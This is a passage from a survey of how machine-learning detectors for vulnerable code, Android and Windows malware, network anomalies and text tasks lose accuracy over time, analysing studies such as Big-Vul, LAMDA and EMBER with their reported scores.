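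Big-Vul's labels are unreliable. Two of the researchers read 70 randomly chosen "vulnerable" functions from each dataset and judged whether each one was relevant to the reported flaw. In Big-Vul, 38 were. The margin of error is about ten points, but the problem is clearly large. The most common error was a link to the wrong fix, especially for Chromium. Big-Vul also labels every function changed in the same update as a security fix as vulnerable, although programmers often use these updates to tidy up or reorganise other code.

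Wrong labels can mask decay. Suppose a model's recall on genuine vulnerabilities falls by 20 points, while its recall on mislabelled functions stays the same. If 54% of the labels are correct, measured recall falls by only about 11 points. If 29% are correct, as in D2A, it falls by about six.

The labels of non-vulnerable functions are even less certain, because nobody can prove that a function has no flaws. Big-Vul contains functions labelled non-vulnerable at one date and vulnerable later, after someone found the flaw. People have had the least time to find flaws in the newest functions. If a detector flags a flaw that nobody has found yet, the result is counted as a false positive, so measured precision could fall in the newest test parts even if the detector is as good as before.

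This last error would create a decline, and Croft and colleagues found none. None of the three scores had a significant trend in any of the three datasets, and each test part of Big-Vul is large enough that a steep, steady fall would probably have shown up. The experiment therefore makes a steep decline across the later parts of Big-Vul unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a slow decline or a sudden drop just after the training period.

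### The opposite result for code changes

Croft and colleagues adapted their time split from a study that had found clear decay. McIntosh and Kamei (2018), in *Are Fix-Inducing Changes a Moving Target?*, examined 37,524 code changes in two large open-source projects, Qt and OpenStack. They used just-in-time defect prediction models, which predict whether a change will introduce a bug that later needs fixing, at the time a programmer submits it. Both ROC-AUC and the Brier score, which measures the error in predicted probabilities, got considerably worse a year after training. McIntosh and Kamei recommend retraining on data from the last three months.

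The two studies' models differ in what they predict and in their input. LineVul takes the code of a function as input, while the just-in-time models use facts about a change, such as its size, the number of files it affects, its author's experience and its review history. These facts can shift quickly as a project grows and people join or leave, but the C language stays much the same.

McIntosh and Kamei's earlier study also had a stronger design. They divided the history into three- or six-month periods, trained a model on each period and tested it on all the later ones. Their results fill the upper half of a drift matrix, whereas Croft and colleagues filled part of one row. McIntosh and Kamei also trained models on all the data up to each period, and these lost predictive power just as quickly.

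Later work suggests that decay in defect prediction depends on the project. In *Does chronology matter in JIT defect prediction?*, Jahanshahi, Jothimani and colleagues (2021) repeated the original study on the same data and got the same result. They then studied four other projects (Mozilla, PostgreSQL and two parts of the programming tool Eclipse), with more than 218,000 changes in all, and concluded that predictive power in these projects did not change over time.

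They had also switched from logistic regression to random forests, which combine many decision trees. This probably doesn't explain the difference, because they report that the original finding also holds for random forests. Their own results do include a case where an older model did worse on the same test data. A model trained on the second six-month period had a ROC-AUC of 0.69 on the seventh period, while one trained on the sixth had 0.73. A single difference like this could be due to chance. They still advise developers to keep retraining.

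Label errors may have exaggerated the original decay in OpenStack. In *Watch out for Extrinsic Bugs!*, Rodríguez-Pérez, Nagappan and Robles (2020) reviewed the 1,880 bug reports behind the OpenStack data by hand and found that 29.1% did not describe bugs. Another 11.3% described bugs caused by something outside OpenStack, such as a change in someone else's software. When the researchers stopped blaming OpenStack changes for these outside bugs, the models still lost predictive power after a year, but their scores were more stable. Labels can also have the opposite effect, and in Big-Vul they may hide some of the decay.

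### Labels as people knew them at the time

A vulnerability dataset reflects what people knew when they compiled it. If someone discovers a flaw in 2015 in a function written in 2012, a dataset compiled after that labels the function vulnerable. A researcher who trains a model on "data up to 2013" may include that label, although nobody knew about the flaw in 2013. The fixed version of the function, which the model would learn as an example of safe code, did not exist then either.

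Paramitha, Feng and Massacci (2025), in *Today's Cat Is Tomorrow's Dog*, rebuilt four datasets to avoid this. Three were the parts of Big-Vul from the Linux kernel, the encryption library OpenSSL and the PDF library Poppler. The fourth came with an earlier detector, Vuldeepecker. For each year, they kept only the functions whose vulnerability had already appeared in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). They trained five detectors on most of these functions, then tested them on the rest and on functions whose vulnerabilities appeared the following year.

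They expected performance to rise over the years as the training set grew. In 40 Mann–Kendall tests, covering precision and recall for each detector and dataset, they found one significant trend, an increase in Vuldeepecker's recall on its own dataset. They conclude that most of the models are not really learning.

These tests had limited power too. To allow for multiple tests, Paramitha and colleagues required a p-value below 0.0125. Poppler has at most five test years, and the smallest possible two-sided p-value with five periods is 0.017, so none of its ten tests could have been significant. One of Poppler's test sets also contains only one function. OpenSSL has six test years, so its scores would have had to rise every year or fall every year to reach significance.

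More importantly, these trends don't measure decay, because the gap between training and test data stayed at about a year while the training set grew.

Comparing each detector's two tests is more informative, because it shows how much performance drops between held-out functions from the period it was trained on and functions from the next year. On Linux, LineVul's precision and recall each differed by less than two points on average. On the Vuldeepecker data, both fell by more than 35 points. Over all four datasets, recall was significantly lower on the next year's functions for three of the five detectors.

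Drift is only one possible reason for the fall. The held-out functions came from a random split, so code from a single vulnerability could be in both the training and held-out sets, whereas the next year's vulnerabilities were all new to the detector. Performance could therefore fall because the vulnerabilities were unfamiliar, even if they were no different in kind from the old ones. The Linux result suggests that a one-year gap need not reduce performance much in a large, long-running project.

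In a further experiment, Paramitha and colleagues added functions that people believed safe at the time but later found to be vulnerable. They counted these functions as negatives, based on the labels of the time. For most detectors and datasets, recall stayed the same but precision dropped, because the detectors flagged most of the added functions. These warnings were correct, but a company monitoring a detector with current labels would count them as false alarms.

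### Two-month windows

Dou and colleagues ran the longest series of tests on vulnerable code, with 42 two-month windows from 2018 to 2024. Phi-2's average macro-F1 of 0.651 comes from tests one window ahead, so it doesn't measure how well a model would perform after several years without retraining.

They did test longer gaps, but only on older data. The model trained on a single window had the following average scores on earlier windows.

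| Distance back from the training window | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.713 |
| 6 months | 0.701 |
| 10 months | 0.689 |
| 12 months | 0.693 |

The score falls by about two points as the distance grows from two months to a year. This small drop is the closest the study comes to measuring decay. It may underestimate the loss on future data, because a model can lose accuracy faster on later data than on earlier data.

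Performance is already asymmetric at two months, with the models averaging 0.713 on the previous window and 0.651 on the next one. This is possibly because later windows tend to be larger, so a model tested on the window before its own often had more training data than one tested on the window after. Phi-2's pretraining data may also have included more of the older code, or the newer vulnerabilities may be harder. The published averages aren't enough to separate these explanations.

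The task leaves little room for performance to decay. Dou and colleagues use a function before its fix as the vulnerable example and the same function after the fix as the safe one, and the two may differ by only a few lines. Training on recent vulnerabilities raised phi-2's macro-F1 by about 15 points, from 0.504 without any fine-tuning.

Scores also varied more between windows than over any gap Dou and colleagues tested. The one-step-ahead score ranged from 0.539, for May and June 2019, to 0.714. The researchers link the low point to a wave of processor flaws that followed the discovery of two others, Spectre and Meltdown. They link another weak window, May and June 2020, to the rush to move services online early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not test them. A short record that ended in one of these windows could appear to show decay.

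Over the same years, publicly disclosed vulnerabilities rose from around 400 a month to more than 2,000. Dou and colleagues suggest that more security checks, automated discovery tools and wider use of open-source software all contributed. If automated tools find different kinds of flaws than people did, results from data ending in 2024 may not apply to flaws the tools find later.

### New vulnerabilities in Linux and Chromium

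Detectors do very badly on one set of recent vulnerabilities. Lu and Lagaisse (2025), in *From Lab to Reality*, built a test set called VentiVul from 200 vulnerabilities disclosed from May 2025 onwards, half in Linux and half in Chromium. About 2% of its functions are vulnerable (263 of 13,326). They trained two detectors, LineVul and ReVeal, on four older datasets and applied them to VentiVul without retraining. F1 was between 3.5% and 8.7%, compared with the 3.9% that flagging every function would give.

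Vulnerable functions are far rarer in VentiVul than in most of the training datasets, and F1 falls when positives become rarer. This explains much of what looks like a collapse over time. The third column of the next table, calculated from the published precision and recall, shows what LineVul's F1 would be if its recall and false positive rate stayed the same but the share of vulnerable functions changed to 2%.

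| LineVul trained on | F1 on the same dataset | F1 expected with 2% vulnerable | F1 on VentiVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juliet (artificial examples) | 94.5% | 57% | 4.4% |
| Devign | 60.1% | 8% | 3.9% |
| Big-Vul | 91.0% | 89% | 6.9% |
| ICVul | 51.7% | 4% | 4.3% |

The rarity of vulnerable functions is enough to explain nearly all of the fall for the models trained on Devign and ICVul, but almost none of it for the model trained on Big-Vul. That model's recall dropped from 86% to 35%, and its false positive rate rose from about 0.2% to about 18%.

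But the Big-Vul model also fails on older data, with an F1 of 1.9% on Devign, which came out before Big-Vul. It had learned something that hardly works outside Big-Vul, perhaps because of how the dataset's functions were collected and labelled. If LineVul relies on a quirk of the dataset that is the same every year, its score in the time-split test by Croft and colleagues will stay level however much vulnerabilities change.

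The model trained on Big-Vul flagged at least one vulnerable function for 76% of the Chromium vulnerabilities and for none of the Linux ones. The model trained on ICVul did so for 50% of the Chromium vulnerabilities and 96% of the Linux ones. The Chromium and Linux halves of VentiVul start from the same date, so the age of the models can't explain why each did better on a different project.

Lu and Lagaisse also tested four general or code-specialised language models without further training. The newest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, came out in April 2025, a month before the first vulnerabilities in the test. None of the four had an F1 above 5.4% when unreadable answers counted as errors. Qwen3 had little time to go out of date, so the task must be hard. Each model receives only one function, without the code that calls it, and some flaws may be impossible to recognise that way.

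The hardest task is telling a vulnerable function from its repaired version. Trained detectors labelled both versions correctly in at most 5.4% of pairs, and language models in at most 5.8%. Measuring how much of this failure comes from drift would require running the same models on a set of older vulnerabilities from the same two projects, with the same share of vulnerable functions.

### Descriptions change faster than code

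Written descriptions of vulnerabilities show change more clearly than the code does. Each NVD entry includes a short description of the flaw, naming products, versions and attacks. Le, Sabir and Babar (2021), in *Automated Software Vulnerability Assessment with Concept Drift*, studied 105,124 entries dated up to 2018. An average of 7,345 new terms appeared each year between 2000 and 2017. "Android", for example, first appeared in 2008, the year Google released it.

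The highest count was 14,684 new terms in 2017, but this doesn't necessarily mean the language was changing faster. The database received more than 13,000 new vulnerabilities that year, and larger collections of text contain more distinct words even when the language hasn't changed.

Le and colleagues trained models to predict seven characteristics of a vulnerability from its description, such as its severity and whether an attacker could use it to read confidential data. They chose their models by repeatedly training on earlier years and testing on the following year, then tested the final models on a separate, later set of 28,883 entries. The scores below are F1 averaged over each characteristic's possible values, weighted by how common each value is.

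| Characteristic | Next-year tests during model selection | Later test set, words only | Later test set, words and word fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | 0.840 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Integrity | 0.861 | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| Availability | 0.782 | 0.702 | 0.711 |
| Access vector | 0.914 | 0.894 | 0.901 |
| Access complexity | 0.758 | 0.691 | 0.673 |
| Authentication | 0.972 | 0.832 | 0.844 |
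| Severity | 0.811 | 0.675 | 0.663 |

All seven scores were lower on the later data, and the score for severity fell by about 14 points. The second and third columns are not strictly comparable, because the second shows the best model for each characteristic, while the words-only model in the third is a standard random forest. The fourth column uses the same types of classifier as the second, and its scores are also all lower.

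New vocabulary seems to account for little of this. The word fragments of two to six letters, which let a model recognise part of a word it has never seen, made the models slightly better on some characteristics and slightly worse on others. When Le and colleagues built a word list from the data before each year and checked it against later entries, they found only 64 descriptions with no listed words. Most descriptions of a new product still use familiar terms for the attack and its effects. The models may have done worse because the mix of vulnerabilities changed, or because the people who assign the ratings began to judge similar flaws differently. Separating those causes would require scores for each later year and a model trained on recent entries for comparison.

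## Malware and network traffic: large but uneven decay

Tests on Android malware have found a lot of decay, whereas tests on vulnerable code found little clear decay. The Android malware detectors lost around half of their F1 within three or four years. The decline is rarely smooth, and it is often small for Windows programs and PDF files.

### Android apps from 2014 to 2018

The experiment behind the three *TESSERACT* constraints made time splits common in malware research. Pendlebury and colleagues took 129,728 apps from AndroZoo, a public archive of apps from Google Play and other stores. They counted an app as harmless if no antivirus program on VirusTotal flagged it and as malware if at least four did, and left out apps flagged by one to three. About 10% of the apps were malware.

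They tested two well-known detectors. Drebin applies a linear model to information in an app's files, such as the permissions it requests and the functions it calls. MaMaDroid applies a random forest to data on which functions call which others. The table gives the F1 of each detector.

| Test | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation over all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training on later apps, testing on older ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
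| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Age explains only part of the fall from 0.91 to 0.58, because cross-validation also gave the detectors more training data, from all three years. The second row shows that both detectors performed better on data older than their training data than on newer data.

The choice of test also changed which method looked best. MaMaDroid had the highest published score, but on data that was mostly malware. With 10% malware, Drebin tied in cross-validation with a deep-learning detector that uses the same features, and MaMaDroid scored lower than both. In the time split, the deep-learning detector scored highest.

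That lead did not last in the extended version of the study, in which Kan and colleagues used 259,230 apps and continued the test to the end of 2018. They again trained only on data from 2014 and kept the share of malware near 10% in every month. The table gives the average F1 for each test year.

| Test year | Drebin | Deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
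| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

Most of the decline had occurred by early 2017, and after that the scores moved up and down. Drebin averaged 0.31 in the first quarter of 2017, 0.55 in the third quarter of 2018 and 0.14 in the fourth. A test would therefore have seemed to show a recovery if it ended in September 2018 but a collapse if it ended that December.

Kan and colleagues also retrained Drebin every month on all the apps up to that point. This helps to distinguish decline caused by an outdated detector from decline caused by harder apps. The retrained version averaged 0.81 in the first two years and 0.79 over all four, which implies about 0.78 in the last two. The fixed version averaged 0.61 in the first two years and 0.39 in the last two. Later apps were therefore not much harder for an up-to-date detector, and most of the fixed detector's decline came from its age. However, the retrained version's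 growing training set may have hidden some increase in difficulty.

### LAMDA: a million apps from 2013 to 2025

The longest test so far uses LAMDA, a dataset by Haque and colleagues of 1,008,381 apps from AndroZoo, 37% of them malware. It covers every year from 2013 to 2025 except 2015, for which AndroZoo had no valid entries. As before, apps with no flags are labelled harmless, those with four or more are labelled malware, and those with one to three are excluded. Each app is described by 4,561 yes-or-no features of the kind Drebin uses.

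The researchers trained detectors on data from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year as a reference test. They tested the detectors on a near region (2016 and 2017) and a far region (2018 to 2025). The table shows the results in percent for LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. The figure after each ± is the standard deviation over years and five training runs.

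| Score | Reference months | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 97.5 ± 0.2 | 59.5 ± 28.2 | 47.2 ± 27.3 |
| ROC-AUC | 99.6 ± 0.0 | 74.1 ± 23.8 | 78.0 ± 20.8 |
| False negative rate | 1.7 ± 0.3 | 50.5 ± 30.8 | 64.1 ± 23.0 |
| False positive rate | 2.7 ± 0.5 | 1.9 ± 1.0 | 1.3 ± 1.0 |

Three other detectors followed the same pattern, with F1 falling from 95–97% in the reference months to 42–48% in the far region. The reference test is slightly too easy, because the training data for the last month of 2013 include most of 2014. Haque and colleagues also chose the features using apps from every year, but neither flaw could account for a fall of 50 points.

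The spreads suggest a sudden drop in performance, although the averages alone suggest a steady decline. The near region has only two years, so if the five runs agreed closely, a standard deviation of 28 points around a mean F1 of 59.5% implies an F1 of about 88% in 2016 and 31% in 2017. By the same calculation, recall fell from about 80% to 19%. The detector was therefore still fairly good two years after training, but failed within the next year.

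LightGBM's ROC-AUC in 2017 works out to about 50%, no better than guessing. Yet it caught about a fifth of the malware with few false alarms, so it must have given most of the malware it missed lower malware scores than a typical harmless app. A neural network trained on the same data had a ROC-AUC of roughly 72% that year, so part of LightGBM's failure was specific to that model.

F1 rose again after 2018 and stayed above its 2018 level through 2022, then dropped sharply between 2023 and 2024. The recovery is why ROC-AUC is higher in the far region than in the near one for LightGBM and two of the other three detectors. Distance in time alone can't explain why scores rose as the gap grew from four years to eight.

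### What the changing share of malware does to LAMDA

Haque and colleagues aimed for 50,000 malicious and 50,000 harmless apps per year but could not always find enough malware.

| Year | Malware apps | Share of the year's apps |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 45,756 | 45% |
| 2016 | 45,134 | 41% |
| 2017 | 21,359 | 22% |
| 2018 | 39,350 | 38% |
| 2020 | 46,355 | 45% |
| 2022 | 41,648 | 48% |
| 2023 | 7,892 | 15% |
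| 2024 | 794 | 1.6% |
| 2025 | 23 | 0.05% |

F1 falls when positives become rare, but this has little effect on the 2017 score. With recall near 19%, raising the share of malware from 22% to 45% would increase F1 by a point or two at most.

Malware made up a smaller share of the apps in the last two years, which lowers F1 even if the detector performs the same. A detector with LightGBM's average recall and false positive rate for the far region would have an F1 of 52% in a year with 45% malware, 34% in 2024 and 3% in 2025. The far average gives each year the same weight, so the 23 malware apps from 2025 count as much as the 46,355 from 2020. If F1 was close to zero in 2025, the other seven years averaged about 54%.

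The same imbalance affects the comparison of the data. Haque and colleagues found that the Jeffreys divergence between two years' features was generally larger the further apart the years were, reaching 7.0 between 2014 and 2025, and that it varied most from 2022 to 2025. But nearly half of the 2014 apps are malware and almost none of the 2025 apps are, so some of the divergence between those two years is label drift. Comparing only the harmless apps from each year would remove the label drift.

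False positives stayed low throughout, but this depended partly on the features and the model. When the researchers cut the features from 4,561 to about 900, a linear detector's false positive rate in the near region rose from 4.7% to 17.1%, while LightGBM's rose only to 5.9%. A low false positive rate therefore doesn't prove that harmless apps have stayed the same.

### A dataset where the score stopped falling

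For comparison, Haque and colleagues ran the same detectors on API Graph, a dataset of Android apps from 2012 to 2018. They trained on the 2012 apps and tested separately on those from 2013, from 2014 and from 2015 to 2018. LightGBM's F1 fell from 86.0% in 2013 to 66.8% in 2014 and was 68.2% in 2015 to 2018. Its false negative rate over the same periods was 22.4%, 47.7% and 45.0%.

The first of these scores was measured about a year after training, so the full loss since training is probably larger than the table suggests. After 2014 the average stayed level until the API Graph data end in 2018. Haque and colleagues take this as a sign that API Graph contains less drift than LAMDA, but the data end too early to tell whether the average would have stayed level for as long as LAMDA runs.

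A detector's score can stop falling and still be well below what an up-to-date detector would reach. In *ADAPT*, Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025) trained detectors on API Graph's 2012 apps and tested them on apps from July 2013 to the end of 2018. Without updates, XGBoost, another method based on decision trees, levelled off at an average F1 of 66.5%, about 19 points below the 85.5% it averaged when retrained each month with the true labels.

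### Why malware changes

Malware authors have a reason to make detectors fail. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that some upload early versions of their programs to services such as VirusTotal and alter the code until no detector flags it. They can compress or encrypt a program, add useless code or rename its parts without changing what it does. The Android trojan SoumniBot garbles the file in which an app declares its permissions and components, so that analysis tools can't read it properly.

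Programs also change for reasons unrelated to evasion. Kalný and colleagues write that programmers fix bugs, add functions or adapt a program to another system, and that programs also change when a compiler or software library does. New versions of Android also add functions that both harmless and malicious apps start to use.

New families are the other main source of drift. Haque and colleagues counted 1,380 families in LAMDA, only ten of which appear in every year from 2013 to 2024. Most of those ten kept similar features from year to year, but the features of three changed sharply around 2017 and 2018, when the detectors did badly. Malware outside any recurring family made up 5% of the malware in 2014, 42% in 2017 and 84% in 2021.

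New families can't be the whole explanation, because detectors did better in 2019 to 2022 than in 2017 and 2018, even though the share of one-off malware was higher in most of the later years. A program with a new family name can still request the same permissions as older malware. Family names also come from antivirus programs, and the way they assign names may have changed.

Malware seems to drift more than harmless software does. Kalný and colleagues cite earlier Android research in which harmless apps contributed little to the loss of performance. Alam and colleagues found that their detectors were consistently less confident about malware than about harmless apps in later months. This evidence is weaker, because malware was the rarer class in training and classifiers tend to be less confident about rare classes. In LAMDA, the false positive rate stayed steady while the false negative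 rate rose, which also suggests that malware drifts more.

### Labels that settle late

Nobody knows for certain which of a million apps are malicious, so these datasets rely on antivirus verdicts. The verdicts change as antivirus companies examine more samples. Pendlebury and colleagues ended their test in December 2016 partly to give the verdicts the usual year to settle.

Detectors can therefore look better on recent test periods than they are. Suppose 100 malicious apps appear in a month. Antivirus programs flag 60 at once because they resemble older malware, and take a year to flag the other 40. A detector catches 90% of the familiar apps and 20% of the unfamiliar ones. Its measured recall is 90% at first, when only the familiar apps count as malware, and 62% a year later, when all 100 do. In the early test, the eight unfamiliar apps it caught would count as false alarms if no antivirus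 program had flagged them yet. A rule that discards apps with one to three flags would exclude any of the eight in that range.

Slow verdicts may also partly explain why LAMDA has so little malware from 2024 and 2025. Haque and colleagues attribute the shortage to their four-flag rule and the small number of recent samples in AndroZoo. They also found that malware from 2022 onwards tends to have few flags, though they suggest this is because of better evasion or changed antivirus criteria.

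The labels on old apps also change. Haque and colleagues compared the flag counts stored in AndroZoo with newer VirusTotal reports. They found that 91% of the malware from 2013 now had more flags, while 48% of the malware from 2017 had fewer, and 1,108 of the 21,359 apps would now count as harmless. So the labels are unusually doubtful for 2017, the year in which detectors failed most clearly.

Doubtful labels still can't explain the failure. For 5,061 of the 2017 malware apps, the number of flags had dropped by more than half. Even if all of these apps were harmless and LightGBM had classified none of them as malware, its recall would rise only from about 19% to 25%.

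Haque and colleagues also ran tests that kept only malware with a particular number of antivirus flags. With exactly four flags, LightGBM's F1 was 85% in the reference months, 24% in the near region and 13% in the far region. With exactly ten flags, it was 86%, 20% and 16%. These tests contain much less malware than the main one, which lowers F1, so the levels are not comparable with the earlier table. But F1 fell steeply both when antivirus programs largely agreed and when they barely did.

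### Windows programs and PDF files

The same kind of detector's performance decays much more slowly on some other datasets. Alam and colleagues used five datasets to compare XGBoost without updates to XGBoost retrained every month with true labels. BODMAS and EMBER are collections of Windows programs. The scores are average monthly F1 in percent.

| Dataset | Training period | Test period | Never updated | Retrained monthly |
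|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android, Drebin features | 2019 | July 2020 – December 2021 | 44.9 | 68.3 |
| Android, API Graph | 2012 | July 2013 – December 2018 | 66.5 | 85.5 |
| Windows, BODMAS | October – December 2019 | April – September 2020 | 99.2 | 99.6 |
| Windows, EMBER | January 2018 | February – December 2018 | 92.3 | 93.1 |
| PDF files | Part of two weeks in 2012 | Six later weeks in 2012 | 97.9 | 99.2 |

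Updating the detector raised scores by 19 to 23 points on Android but by less than one point on Windows. The Windows and PDF tests also cover less time, so the comparison partly reflects the difference in test length. But the old detector already did very badly in the first Android test, which begins only six months after training ends and lasts 18 months. That test has only 822 malicious apps, or about 46 a month, so its monthly scores are noisy.

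Kan and colleagues suggest that Windows changes more slowly than Android, and that the PDF format is more stable still. They trained a random forest on four weeks of PDF files from 2012, and its scores stayed stable over the next ten weeks, with an average F1 of 0.97. They add that ten weeks may be too short for drift to appear.

A longer test on Windows shows how the way files are collected can lower a model's score. Kan and colleagues trained on the first three months of EMBER's 2017 data and tested on the following 21 months. F1 averaged 0.80, but it dropped markedly in early 2018 and stayed at the lower level. EMBER's creators had deliberately put harder-to-detect malware into the 2018 edition. Because the drop coincides with this change in file selection, it can't be used to estimate a natural rate of decay. Alam and colleagues trained and tested within 2018, so their result doesn't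 span the change.

The newest edition, EMBER2024, covers September 2023 to December 2024. In *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, Alharbi and Syed (2026) describe its standard split, which has 52 weeks for training and the next 12 for testing. The dataset's Windows part has 45,000 files per week, and half of the test files are malware, which removes most label drift. Alharbi and Syed report that the dataset's creators observed simple LightGBM detectors withstanding several weeks of drift. Their plan for their own test specifies what to do if performance never falls. On the older EMBER data, going eleven months without retraining lowered XGBoost's performance by less than a point compared with monthly retraining, so a twelve-week test would be unlikely to show much decay.

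Drift in EMBER2024 is also visible at the level of malware families. Kalný and colleagues trained small decision trees on successive periods for six families and checked whether changes in the trees' rules coincided with a loss of accuracy. The results depended on the period length and on how they compared the rules. Only one combination of period length and comparison method, which used two-month periods, gave a positive relationship for every pair of families, and no method was best in all cases. They dropped about 10% of the files because the dates inside them conflicted with VirusTotal's records.

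Classifiers that tell malware families apart, rather than detect malware, can also lose accuracy over time. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* compares retrained and fixed classifiers on 20 combinations of families. Retraining whenever a drift detector raised an alarm gave much higher accuracy than never retraining, and only slightly lower accuracy than retraining at regular intervals.

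### Network traffic

The three test regions in LAMDA follow the design of AnoShift, a 2022 benchmark by Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues that covers ten years of network traffic. AnoShift is for testing anomaly detectors, which learn what traffic usually looks like and flag anything unusual, without training on labelled attacks.

This exposes anomaly detectors to a kind of drift that barely affected the LAMDA detectors. If a company's staff start to use video calls, ordinary traffic changes, and an anomaly detector may flag harmless connections even though the attacks have not changed. The detector can still catch a new attack if the attack looks unusual. ROC-AUC depends on how the detector ranks attacks against ordinary traffic, so a change in either can lower the score. Reporting the detection rate and the false alarm rate for each year, at a fixed threshold, would help to distinguish these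 two causes.

### Detectors that use a language model

Saul and colleagues tested whether rules written by a language model lose less performance over time than ordinary classifiers. They used the BODMAS files for which they could get a behaviour report. This report records what a program did when run in an isolated environment, such as which files it created and which settings it changed.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro generated 13,998 detection rules from reports on 4,307 malicious programs first seen by September 2019. The researchers kept the 8,648 rules that passed several checks, including flagging none of 7,006 harmless programs, and then grouped similar rules. A program counts as malware if it matches more than six groups and as harmless if it matches none. If it matches one to six groups, the language model classifies it.

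They compared this system with decision trees trained on static features, which describe a file without running it. Over the next year, the decision trees' F1 fell from 0.975 to 0.91, while the rules' F1 stayed fairly steady. Both systems averaged 0.966, so the averages alone would not have shown this difference. The next table shows the share of malware each system missed in the first and last test months.

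| | October 2019 | September 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, families in the training data | 3.6% | 15.3% |
| Decision trees, new families | 50.3% | 27.0% |
| Rules, families in the training data | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| Rules, new families | 24.1% | 16.8% |
| Share of malware from new families | 3.4% | 15.1% |

Saul and colleagues emphasise that the rules do better on new families, but known families account for most of the decision trees' decline. The trees' overall miss rate rose from 5.2% to 17.1%. Known families, which had changed since training, contributed 10.6 points of that rise, averaged over the order of the changes. The growing share of new families added 3.4 points, and the lower miss rate on those families subtracted 2.2.

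Three other detectors used the same behaviour reports without a language model, and all of them got worse in the later months, so the reports alone don't explain why the rules held up. Saul and colleagues suggest that the language model draws on general knowledge to ignore coincidences. In an older collection of reports, for example, traces of the music service Spotify occurred only in malware, so an ordinary classifier would treat them as a sign of malware.

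Gemini 3 Pro may also have learned during training how malware behaved in 2020, before it wrote rules from 2019 samples. Its knowledge cutoff is January 2025, more than four years after the last test file appeared. To check this, the researchers collected 4,896 malicious programs first seen in 2026. A newer Gemini model with the same cutoff wrote rules from 4,307 of them, and those rules caught 93.9% of the other 589, compared with 94.2% for the rules alone on BODMAS.

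This check shows that the method works on malware the model can't have memorised. It doesn't measure decay, because the programs used to write the rules and those used to test them all date from 2026. A stronger test would take rules written from malware that appeared after the model's cutoff and apply them to malware from a year later.

The decision trees' decline is in some doubt, since Alam and colleagues found almost no decline on the same dataset. Their XGBoost detector, never updated, missed 1.2% of the malware from April to September 2020, while the decision trees of Saul and colleagues missed about 9% on average. Alam and colleagues trained on later data, from October to December 2019, and on more than twice as many files. To keep false alarms near 0.1%, Saul and colleagues also had the trees flag a program only if its score was above 0.983 out of 1. With a threshold that high, malware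 only slightly less familiar than before can go undetected.

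## Text, images and database records: decay depends on the task

In 2021 two groups tested whether language models do worse on newer text and got seemingly conflicting results, mostly because they chose different tasks and counted different things as decay. Luu and colleagues found larger losses than earlier work had reported. Agarwal and Nenkova, in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, found that performance decayed on some tasks but not on others.

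### Eight text tasks

Luu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on data from one period at a time. The table gives their results for the oldest and newest periods of each task, averaged over five training runs. Scores are macro-F1 in percent, except for summarization, where they measure overlap with a reference summary.

| Task | Years covered | Old model, old text | Old model, new text | New model, new text |
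|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher of a news article | 2009–2016 | 94.1 | 52.4 | 88.2 |
| Party of the politician who wrote a tweet | 2015–2020 | 91.4 | 48.4 | 78.0 |
| Type of a scientific term | 1980–2016 | 67.9 | 57.2 | 72.5 |
| Conference that published an AI paper | 2009–2020 | 79.0 | 72.0 | 85.0 |
| Main framing of a news story | 2009–2016 | 27.0 | 26.0 | 33.4 |
| Type of a name in a tweet | 2014–2019 | 74.3 | 68.9 | 74.6 |
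| Summary of a news article | 2009–2016 | 36.4 | 29.0 | 31.8 |
| Star rating of a restaurant review | 2013–2019 | 58.6 | 58.3 | 58.3 |

The last two columns use the same test text, so the difference between them is the performance lost by training on older data. This loss ranges from 36 points for publishers to zero for restaurant reviews. The TD score, which averages the yearly loss over all test periods, ranges from 7.72 points for political party to 0.26 for restaurant reviews. Every slope except the one for restaurant reviews was statistically significant.

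The party classifier trained on 2015 tweets did no better than chance on tweets from 2020. One reason is label drift: Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed. A fixed test set doesn't remove this effect, because the older model learned to predict "Republican" more often. Conditional drift is probably another reason. The presidency changed parties in January 2017, so a tweet attacking the president probably came from a Republican in 2015 and from a Democrat in 2019. Label drift can't explain the decline in performance on publisher classification, because Luu and colleagues used equal numbers of articles from each publisher.

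Two of the tasks use tweets, but the yearly loss was 7.72 points for political party and 0.96 points for types of name.

### Getting worse and falling behind

Agarwal and Nenkova also trained each model on a single period, but they tested it on all the later periods. Their tasks were finding names in tweets, restoring capital letters in *New York Times* sentences, detecting negative Amazon reviews, and assigning *New York Times* articles to sections such as sports or business. The models included RoBERTa, which had extensive pretraining, and a smaller network with none. The scores are F1 in percent.

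| Task | Model | Old model, first later period | Old model, last period | New model, last period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names in tweets, 2014–2019 | RoBERTa | 67.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 |
| | No pretraining | 21.8 | 10.1 | 23.9 |
| Capital letters, 1987–2004 | RoBERTa | 97.5 | 94.4 | 95.6 |
| | No pretraining | 89.0 | 86.0 | 88.2 |
| Negative reviews, 2001–2018 | RoBERTa | 69.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 |
| | No pretraining | 41.6 | 37.7 | 59.7 |
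| Newspaper section, 1987–2004 | RoBERTa | 84.2 | 78.2 | 86.6 |
| | No pretraining | 59.7 | 48.0 | 68.6 |

Across all starting periods, RoBERTa's scores fell significantly for newspaper sections and rose significantly for reviews. The changes for names and capital letters were not significant.

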